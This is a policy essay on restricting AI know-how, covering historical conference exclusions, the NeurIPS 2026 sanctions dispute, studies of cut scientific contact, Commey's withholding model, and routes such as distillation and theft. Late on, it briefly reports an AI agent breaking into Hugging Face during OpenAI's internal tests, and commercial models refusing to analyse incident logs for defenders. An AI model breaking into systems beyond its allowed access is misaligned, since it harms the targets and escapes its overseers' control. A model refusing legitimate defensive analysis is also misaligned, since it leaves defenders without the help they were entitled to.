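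Anthropic's August reporting on the same subject is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version of its risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more and would hardly have helped a competitor.

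The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether a model needs further precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that releasing it could accelerate other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, recognising the case for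 not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument on this point, because Anthropic's reason applies to publication and a confidential reader would not be a competitor. A parliamentary committee is probably more likely to leak than a small evaluator that depends on companies' trust, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report without keeping a copy. If it refuses that too, the evaluators it let in will be the only outsiders who can judge the hidden evidence.

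## Attempts to shut researchers out of conferences, from 1980 to NeurIPS 2026

SecureBio and Anthropic withheld sensitive material but kept working with outsiders. Governments and organisers have also tried to keep researchers out of conferences. At least five well-known attempts have occurred in the United States since 1980, and in three of them the organisers barred more people than the law required.

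### Two Cold War meetings

In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society held an international conference in Santa Barbara, California, on how to make magnetic bubble memory, which stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. This memory kept its contents without power and had no moving parts, which made it attractive for aircraft and missiles. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan two months before the conference, and the Carter administration was tightening its controls on technology. Shortly before the conference, the Commerce Department told the society that letting Soviet-bloc scientists listen would count as exporting technical data, which required a licence.

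The society withdrew its invitations to those scientists. Other foreign participants, including some from China, could attend if they promised in writing not to pass on what they learned. The US government was trying to improve relations with Beijing at the time, so Chinese delegates worried officials less than Hungarian ones. American scientists protested, but the exclusion remained in place.

The argument for restriction was stronger here than in any of the later cases. The conference dealt with materials and manufacturing, where much of the skill is tacit, and the delegates could have questioned the engineers who made the devices. The Soviet Union probably lost little, because cheaper chips and disks drove bubble memory off the market during the 1980s. Officials could not have known that in 1980.

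In August 1982, days before the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (now SPIE) opened a symposium of some 600 papers in San Diego, the Defense Department warned that many papers on research it had funded had not gone through its clearance process. It added that presenting them to an audience that included foreigners could break export-control law. Authors withdrew more than 100 papers, none of which contained classified information. Most of these authors were Americans, and they could hardly refuse because the department paid for their work. The withdrawals also kept the results from Americans in the audience.

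Officials had good reason to worry, because the Soviet Union was systematically collecting Western technology. In January 1982 Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had asked scientists to let the government review sensitive papers before publication, and warned that they might face stricter laws if they refused. His examples of sensitive subjects included computer hardware, lasers and crop projections, which shows how many fields such a review could cover.

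### How much leaked through open science

The National Academy of Sciences was already studying the problem when authors withdrew their papers from the San Diego conference. Its panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, heard classified briefings from the intelligence agencies. It published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, at the end of September 1982.

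The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, some of which had strengthened Soviet weapons. But very little had come through universities or open scientific communication. Soviet agencies relied much more on legal purchases of equipment, illegal purchases through third countries, and spying. The panel thought the United States would gain more from "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead through better research, than from secrecy.

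This is the best official estimate of leakage from the period, but the agencies had examples and no total count, and an idea picked up at a talk is harder to trace than a smuggled machine. The estimate also reflects the technology of 1982, when a Soviet engineer who had read a paper on chip-making still lacked the machines to use it. AI researchers can download much more of what they need, as Moonshot did with Muon's code, so open channels probably carry a larger share of useful know-how today.

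The panel recommended leaving the great majority of university research unrestricted and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. Between the two, it accepted limited controls only if a technology met all of these conditions:

- The field is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic research and its application.
- The technology has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
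- Passing it on would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States is the only source, or the friendly countries that also have the technology protect it equally well.

Muon meets the first condition and arguably the second. The third is doubtful, because cheaper training helps a whole industry and any military benefit comes later and indirectly. Muon fails the fourth, since most of its ingredients were already public and its contributors were spread across several countries. The panel's rule would therefore not have restricted the speedrun. Someone who favours restriction could reply that these conditions suit weapons components better than a general technology such as AI, which may bring a rival large benefits that are neither immediate nor specifically military.

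On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which adopted much of the panel's reasoning. The directive made it national policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results researchers ordinarily publish, as distinct from industrial development and production. To keep federally funded research of this kind secret, the government has to classify it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

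The directive does not override acts of Congress, and it covers only research that the government pays for. It therefore doesn't settle the later question of what a private American organisation may do for a foreign company under sanctions.

### NASA in 2013 and IEEE in 2019

In autumn 2013 NASA staff rejected at least six Chinese nationals, including a researcher at Yale, who had applied to attend a conference at its Ames Research Center in California on results from Kepler, a space telescope that looked for planets around other stars. Since 2011 Congress had barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China or for hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. Earlier in 2013, after a security scare over a Chinese researcher at another centre, NASA had also suspended access for nationals of China and several other countries.

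Several leading American exoplanet researchers refused to attend. Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman behind the 2011 law, then wrote to NASA that the law covered dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, not individuals at a multinational conference. NASA's head, Charles Bolden, blamed mid-level managers who, after months of scrutiny from Congress, had acted without consulting headquarters. NASA reversed the decision in October, before the November conference.

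This exclusion would have prevented almost no transfer, because NASA was already publishing Kepler's data online. The legitimate concern was access to the site, since Ames also does aeronautics research with military uses, and the organisers could have addressed that by holding the conference in a hotel.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes many leading journals in computing and electronics, responded by telling editors not to send manuscripts to reviewers employed by Huawei. It feared that showing them unpublished technical information might count as an export. Huawei staff could still submit papers and attend conferences.

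A reviewer can see a result months before the public does, although many AI researchers post drafts online before review. The China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, urged its members to stop submitting to and reviewing for IEEE's communications society, and a Peking University professor resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the restriction after about a week. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) credits Chinese academics' opposition for the reversal, while *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned blog analysis, points to a clarification from the Commerce Department. According to the blog, the department said that its export rules, which exempt fundamental research, did not restrict peer review. The protests probably made IEEE want a quick answer, and the department's answer allowed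 it to back down.

### The clause in the NeurIPS handbook

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious meetings in AI. Google's Transformer paper appeared there in 2017. The foundation that runs the conference is registered in California, so American law applies even though the main 2026 meeting is in Sydney.

In a handbook for authors published on 23 March 2026, the foundation wrote that US law forbade it to provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It would therefore not accept or publish their papers. To identify these institutions, it linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that enforces sanctions.

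That tool covers organisations under very different restrictions. The SDN list, which also kept people out of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, is the most severe. The tool also includes a Treasury list of companies that the United States links to China's military, but that listing only bars Americans from trading the companies' shares and other securities. The Entity List belongs to another department and regulates exports. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, being on it adds licence requirements and removes most of the usual exceptions to them.

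| List | Department | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services; the US also freezes assets | Militants, drug traffickers, companies accused of helping Iran or Russia |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Americans' trading in the companies' securities | Huawei, SMIC |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of US goods, software and technology without a licence | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University |

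The restrictions in the second row do not stop an American from reviewing a paper. The foundation's link to the wider tool had in effect barred Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. Reuters reported that Huawei had sponsored the conference. The Wire China understood the ban to include the companies' collaborators, so one Huawei researcher on a paper could have kept out co-authors from Tsinghua or Stanford.

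It was less clear whether the rule covered Harbin and Beihang. OFAC's tool doesn't cover the Entity List, but the handbook also referred generally to "trade restrictions", so researchers at the two universities could reasonably have thought it applied to them. An automatic summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) added to the confusion by placing Huawei, SMIC and SenseTime on the SDN list, which would have excluded them even under the narrower rule.

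The best argument for a strict clause is that the foundation was protecting itself. OFAC can fine an organisation for providing a forbidden service even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules, and the foundation has little to gain from testing the limits. There is also a case for excluding the companies on principle. A paper at NeurIPS brings a company prestige and helps it recruit, and some of these companies have supplied surveillance systems to Chinese police.

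The clause, though, would have done more to block transfer from Huawei than to Huawei. NeurIPS papers are free online, so Huawei could still have read all of them. It would have lost the reviewers' comments and a place to publish, and American researchers would have lost Huawei's papers, or at least the reviewed versions.

### The boycott and the apology

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by urging all Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it (詹, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). It said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use in hiring and promotion, if the organisers did not correct the rule promptly.

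Individual researchers also protested. Two senior researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down organising roles. Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused to review and called the policy absurd. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who said the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

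The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. On 27 March it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference and said it would redirect the money to domestic conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), it also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements in applications for projects it funds, though it would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scholarly society had evaluated it. Some reports described this more broadly, as a general refusal to recognise the papers. The measure did little direct harm to researchers who never applied to CAST, but it was a clear political signal.

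NeurIPS reversed the rule the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, accepted responsibility and apologised. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier rules had barred only bodies on the SDN list, and the corrected rule restored that limit.

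The remaining exclusion is still broad. Under *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses papers from anyone on the SDN list and from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with a listed party. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) puts the number of Chinese entities on the list at about 873. In 2022 the Treasury added Skoltech, a Moscow university with an active machine-learning group. Some reports on the dispute wrongly implied that the list covers only militants and drug traffickers.

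The law may not require even this much. In 2004, after a dispute about papers from Iran, Cuba and other embargoed countries, OFAC dropped its demand that journals get permission before editing such papers. It accepted ordinary peer review and copy-editing, but treated substantial rewriting or co-authorship as potentially forbidden. That ruling covered embargoed countries, not organisations on a sanctions list. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC agreed that a conference could let sanctioned people speak under certain conditions, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* stresses that these conditions were narrow. No court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, sensibly suggested that NeurIPS should have told authors whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

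### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

In the weeks after the apology, CAST kept its measures in place, and Chinese researchers debated online whether to submit before the May deadline. A Chinese former NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided against it, fearing that a paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Others were undecided, partly because their co-authors worked in different countries and had different priorities.

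It is still unclear whether these doubts reduced Chinese participation. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Measuring any fall in the Chinese share would require figures by country, and the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) gives none for this year. Attendance is also unknown because the meeting does not open until 6 December, in Sydney, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris.

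Some Chinese researchers have stayed involved. The organising committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University and a chair from the Chinese company Ant Group. On 8 December Tie-Yan Liu, the head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to open the invited talks in Sydney. Liu formerly helped run Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which developed the residual network. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that he will be the first person working for a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main site. The organisers choose the invited speakers, so his invitation doesn't show what thousands of ordinary authors decided.

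IJCAI, another large AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The China Computer Federation lowered the conference's rating from A to B, yet Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. This suggests the federation has less power over where people publish than its threats imply. But a lower rating is milder than a call for a boycott, and some authors may have submitted before they heard about the downgrade.

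IJCAI also shows why submissions and attendance should be counted separately. When it met in Bremen, Germany, 669 people from China registered, more than from any other country, but far fewer seem to have come. One of the organisers largely blamed strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou. No sanctions were involved, but the effect on the researchers who had to stay at home was much the same.

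### Who has the leverage

China's importance to NeurIPS probably made the organisers act faster. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined the institutions behind every paper accepted in 2025. According to The Wire China's report of their analysis, China had overtaken the United States and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor. Other estimates put the share of mainland institutions much lower, at 12–15%, so the ranking is uncertain. *The Economist* estimated that about half of the papers involved researchers who had studied in China, many of whom now work abroad.

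Reviewers may matter even more than submissions. The 2025 conference relied on over 20,000 reviewers, nearly all volunteers. Organisers can make up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share of them, but if reviewers leave, the others have to do more work or do it less carefully. Chinese institutions have no one on the foundation's board, so their strongest means of pressure was to withhold papers and reviews.

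That can't be the whole explanation, because NASA also gave way in 2013, when the excluded group was tiny. Prominent Americans protested on the group's behalf, and the law's author said that NASA had misread it. In the NASA, IEEE and NeurIPS cases, the organisers could retreat without breaking the law. In 1980 and 1982 the government insisted on the restriction, and the organisers gave in. The 2026 boycott fits this pattern because it helped to remove the part of the rule that the foundation had added by mistake, but didn't change the ban on SDN-listed bodies, which the foundation believes the law requires.

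A boycott also harms the people who carry it out. The original clause affected a limited number of companies, while the federation asked every computer scientist in China to stay away. If they had all complied, Chinese researchers would have lost far more access to NeurIPS than the American rule had taken from them, along with the reviews, contacts and recognition that come with taking part.

One longer-term option for Chinese science bodies is to rely less on NeurIPS. In the weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Foreign researchers who came to depend on a leading conference in China would face the same problem, because it would operate under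 Chinese law. The Chinese government has already used that law to restrict what participants in hacking contests may tell foreigners.

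## What happens when contact is cut, and which other routes remain

NeurIPS dropped its rule within days, so the dispute is not evidence of how a lasting exclusion affects research. Economists have measured the effects of other breaks in contact: the cancellation of a conference because of a hurricane, the collapse of scientific exchange in the First World War, and the recent tension between the United States and China.

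### The conference that Hurricane Isaac prevented

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme, with nearly 3,000 papers, was already public, so economists could trace what happened to people who would otherwise have met.

Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used this accident to estimate what a conference does for collaboration. They followed 17,467 political scientists who appeared on the programmes of this meeting or a similar one in the Midwest between 2009 and 2012. The Midwest meeting took place every year. Their basic estimate is

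(change from earlier years at the cancelled meeting) − (change from earlier years at the Midwest meeting)

The subtraction removes anything that affected political scientists in general that year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and most of the studies below use some version of it.

Of the participants, 15.6% later published with someone else from the same meeting. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. It prevented about 76 partnerships among nearly 9 million possible pairs. The lost partnerships were mainly between people from different institutions who worked on related subjects and presumably had few other chances to meet. The participants' total output did not measurably fall, perhaps because they found other co-authors.

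The papers lost some influence too. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) found that papers from the cancelled meeting were about five percentage points less likely to be cited within four years. It estimates that holding a conference raises a paper's chance of being cited by about 40%. The true benefit may be larger, because presenters had already prepared their talks and the association posted the printed programme to everyone.

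AI papers usually reach their readers online, often months before the conference, so a paper that missed NeurIPS would probably lose less attention than papers lost from the cancelled meeting. The result on partnerships applies better to AI, because AI researchers who don't know each other also need some occasion to meet. If it holds in AI, a country that missed one conference would lose some foreign co-authors and hardly any papers, and the other side would lose the same partnerships. Years of exclusion could do more harm, but we can't tell how much from a single cancelled meeting.

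### Enemy scientists in the First World War

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied a much deeper break. From 1914, the First World War cut off scientists in Britain, France and the other Allied countries from those in Germany and its partners, and the Allies then boycotted scientists from the defeated countries until 1926. Date stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

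After the break, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp, relative to research from home, soon fell by about 85%. References to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way. A political refusal to cite the enemy would have affected older papers too, so scientists seem not to have cited the new work because they didn't know about it.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this harmed research by comparing fields that had relied on the best foreign work with fields that had relied on the best work at home. American biochemists, for example, had drawn on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had drawn mostly on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had depended on the other camp's top 1% of papers as among those who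 had depended on its top 3%, and it fell most among the most productive scientists. Scientists who had depended on the other camp's research also introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

The result held up under the obvious checks for other wartime disruptions to science. The affected scientists did not die in greater numbers than others, and leaving out chemists, who did much of the weapons work, changed little. This is the best evidence that isolation can seriously damage research, and that much of the damage comes from losing access to a few leading results.

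For AI, the closest equivalent would be an end to publication. The war stopped the journals as well as the visits, but a Chinese laboratory that can't enter an American contest can still read the papers and often the code. Leading companies that keep their methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1, come closer to the wartime situation, though their secrecy also affects American universities and smaller American companies.

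The wartime break hurt both sides because each had something to offer the other. German scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that China now publishes more AI research than any other country, so American researchers would also lose a great deal in a complete break.

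### US–China tension since 2016

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that it ended in early 2022. Few cases involved espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began investigating hundreds of scientists over undisclosed foreign support.

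Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, measured the effect on scientists in China. They compared researchers who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to researchers who had done the reverse. After 2018 the first group's citations fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and its papers in leading journals by about 9%. The losses were largest among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. American co-authors seem to have been hard to replace, because losing one reduced output by roughly a whole paper, rather than the quarter of a paper one might expect in a team of four.

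Aghion and colleagues call the national effect modest, partly because China's total output fell by only about 4%. But their rough estimate for leading journals shows a larger effect: without the Initiative, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 such papers in 2021 instead of 60,000. They seem to attribute the whole decline in joint papers after 2018 to American policy, although the pandemic also kept researchers apart.

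American scientists' work suffered as well. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared about 35,000 life scientists in the United States who had worked with colleagues in China with about 78,000 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. Relative to the second group, the first group's publications fell by only 2.1% after the NIH investigations began, but citations to its publications fell by about 10%. In interviews, scientists mentioned lost funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to begin joint projects.

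*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that the damage began around 2016, before most of the formal measures. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and many chose other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive, including some with no professional ties to China. Researchers in China who had relied on American science published about as much as before.

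That last result and Aghion and colleagues' finding seem to contradict each other, but both could be right because the studies covered different people. Flynn and colleagues looked at Chinese researchers who had cited American work, and Aghion and colleagues looked at those who had written papers with Americans. Someone who has only read American papers can keep reading them, while a researcher who loses a co-author loses the contact through which tacit knowledge passes. Both results would also fit Collins's laser builders, who learned from people and could not learn from articles alone.

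These studies cover the sciences in general, and evidence on AI is thinner. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less work between China and the United States. China can't easily make up for this in Europe, since *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany have close research ties with the United States but not with China. In patents, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found no significant overall fall in knowledge flows between the two countries, but sharp falls in some fields. The most exposed fields depended heavily on basic research, and the United States was strong in them but only a little ahead of China. Machine learning fits that description fairly well.

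### How a rival can get the same capability elsewhere

Closing a contest matters only if a rival has no equally good route. There are several:

| Route | What the rival gets | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Contests and benchmarks | Tasks, scores, sometimes working code | Chips, and skill in using the code at scale |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | Chips to run it; the training method may be secret |
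| Distillation | A stronger model's answers to train on | Access to that model |
| People who move | Judgement and practical skill | Each person knows only part of the work |
| Theft | Secret code, plans or model weights | The owner's security, and skill in using what it takes |
| Independent discovery | Whatever its own staff work out | Time, and chips for experiments |

An open-weight model transfers far more than a benchmark because the recipient gets the benefit of the computing used to train it. Much of this transfer now goes from China to the United States. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in both countries mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American patents hardly mention these models, but papers by researchers at American companies do, so patents probably understate what American firms gain. Chinese developers also make heavy use of American open models,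 as DeepSeek did of Meta's Llama.

A laboratory can distill a competitor's model without published weights by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI had earlier said it saw signs of DeepSeek training on answers from OpenAI's models.

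Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its count of exchanges is probably accurate. Its claim about which companies were behind the accounts is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic competes with all three. That many exchanges would be enough to matter, since DeepSeek trained R1's smaller versions on about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the number Anthropic reported. If the accusation is right, some of the improvement in Chinese benchmark scores came from Claude's answers rather than from training on public benchmarks.

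Researchers who move between countries carry knowledge that a model's answers and weights don't contain. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38% of China's scientific papers in 2018. China-born researchers working in the United States contributed to 27% of American papers, so this route also benefits both countries. DeepSeek shows that the route matters less than it used to. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

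No rule on contests would have affected either group. American policy may have strengthened this route, since Jia and colleagues found some evidence that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States after 2018. A scientist who moves to China brings years of practice that a Chinese team can't get by downloading a benchmark's tasks.

Theft can save the most time when it includes a model's trained weights, because the thief can then skip the training. The Soviet designers who got Fuchs's description of the American bomb still had to build one, but anyone who copies a model's weights and has enough chips can run it. The China Initiative is a poor measure of how common theft is. It led to only 77 cases, and Thorp (2022) argued in an editorial, *The China Initiative must end*, that investigators had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China early.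 But secret services and skilled hackers try not to leave evidence for prosecutors, so a small number of convictions doesn't show that theft is rare.

A capable rival may also work out the method independently. OpenAI described GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Within a year, Huawei and its Chinese partners announced a 200-billion-parameter model, though its size doesn't show that it was as good. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on models like GPT-3, Cottier (2022) concluded that the main obstacle for those who followed had been access to computing power, followed by engineering expertise. OpenAI's paper had shown that the approach worked, as its o1 announcement did four years later, but most organisations could not afford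 to act on it.

### Better algorithms and scarce chips

Know-how is worth more when better methods drive progress than when bigger computers do. Kaplan (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory that learns the current methods m months sooner can divide the computation it needs by

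6^(m/12)

Average progress amounts to a factor of about 1.6 over three months, 2.4 over six months and 6 over a year. Muon cut the computation for pre-training by nearly half in Moonshot's tests, equivalent to a little over four months of that progress. That is a large contribution from a public contest, although much of the remaining progress happens inside companies that publish little.

Computing power still limits what a rival can do with a method. If an American laboratory has five times as many chips as a Chinese one, and it alone knows a method that halves the computation, its effective advantage is tenfold. If the Chinese laboratory learns the method, the advantage falls to fivefold, and sharing more such methods won't reduce it below that. The laboratory with more chips can also run more experiments, so it is likely to find more of the next methods. Kaplan still calls computing power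 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Scarce chips can make know-how more attractive. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made many more copies of open language-model projects to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers. The timing doesn't prove that the restrictions caused this, since Chinese interest in language models was already growing quickly.

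### A model of who waits when someone withholds AI

Because rivals have other routes, withholding something usually delays them without stopping them, and it delays everyone else too. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) set out this problem mathematically for a company that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence.

The company can keep control of access, let selected defenders use the model before everyone else, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. If it withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, can look for a substitute. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for one, but they often have fewer ways to get it. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait until something is easy to download.

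Each of the first two groups i finds a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year, which makes its average wait 1/λᵢ years. The chance that it has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λᵢt)

so publishing the model today would add, on average,

qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

to what the group can do at that date, where qᵢ is how useful the model is to it. In Commey's illustrative starting values, the adversary waits 1.05 years on average and the defender 1.43. After one year, the adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender a 50% chance. Publication would therefore add 39 points to the adversary's chance and 50 to the defender's.

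This leads to Commey's main result. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster, in other words when λ for adversaries is greater than λ for defenders. The result doesn't mean that the company should publish. To judge that, Commey calculates total welfare as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the continuing benefit of access, including privacy and competition, and H is the harm, which grows as adversaries pull ahead of defenders and as opportunistic misuse spreads. The discount rate ρ sets how much less the future counts than the present, and I is a one-time loss that arises mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

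With the starting values, the best option was to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the range of values, and controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

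The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that the groups search independently at constant rates, that none learns from another's search, and that a substitute either works fully or not at all. Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. The model is therefore most useful for working out what one would need to know before withholding something.

At least one defender has had to find a substitute for commercial AI models. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent, which OpenAI traced to its own internal tests. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines because the weights were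 public.

### A small example, and how far it applies to contests

Suppose an American developer withholds a tool that finds software flaws. A foreign intelligence service would take four months on average to get something as good, and small defenders 16 months. The yearly rates are then 3 and 0.75. After six months:

| | Has a substitute anyway | Added by publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | 78% | 22 points |
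| Small defenders | 31% | 69 points |

Publishing adds about 69 points to what the defenders can do and 22 to what the service can do, so the defenders gain about three times as much if the tool is equally useful to both. Withholding would still be better if the tool did more than about 3.1 times as much harm in the service's hands as it prevented in the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers can also change the answer. If they would hardly ever find a substitute, publication adds nearly 100 points to what they can do. If the service's use does exactly as much harm as the defenders' use prevents, withholding is then better when the opportunists' use does more than about 46% as much harm, because the defenders' gain exceeds the service's by only about 46 points before rounding.

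This fits DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge quite well, because the finalists published complete systems that attackers and defenders could both use. But the cost of running those systems may make them less useful to small defenders than to an intelligence service. Once a system is more than 3.1 times as useful to the service, publishing it helps the service more than it helps the defenders.

Openness is harder to defend for a training recipe, because few organisations other than large laboratories can use one at scale. Muon was probably far more useful to Moonshot than to a small security team, so the usual argument that secrecy mainly hurts the weak is less convincing here. Secrecy would mostly have delayed other researchers, including American ones, who would have lost a cheaper way to train models.

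The case for openness is clearer for a safety benchmark such as HarmBench, because attackers gain very little from releasing it. But benchmarks that contain hazardous questions need the same caution as a dangerous model.

A ban on foreign entrants barely delays a rival if the organisers still publish the tasks and the winning code. Commey's model also leaves out what a rival contributes in return, so it would not count Moonshot's improvements to Muon as a benefit of the speedrun.

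## Rules that governments and organisers can use

An organiser who publishes a contest's tasks and code avoids most American export law, because the controls largely exempt published material. A closed contest carries more legal duties towards foreign entrants than an open one. In 2026 China proposed controls that would cover some open releases, and it has reportedly limited the travel of people who build its leading models.

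### What American export law leaves open

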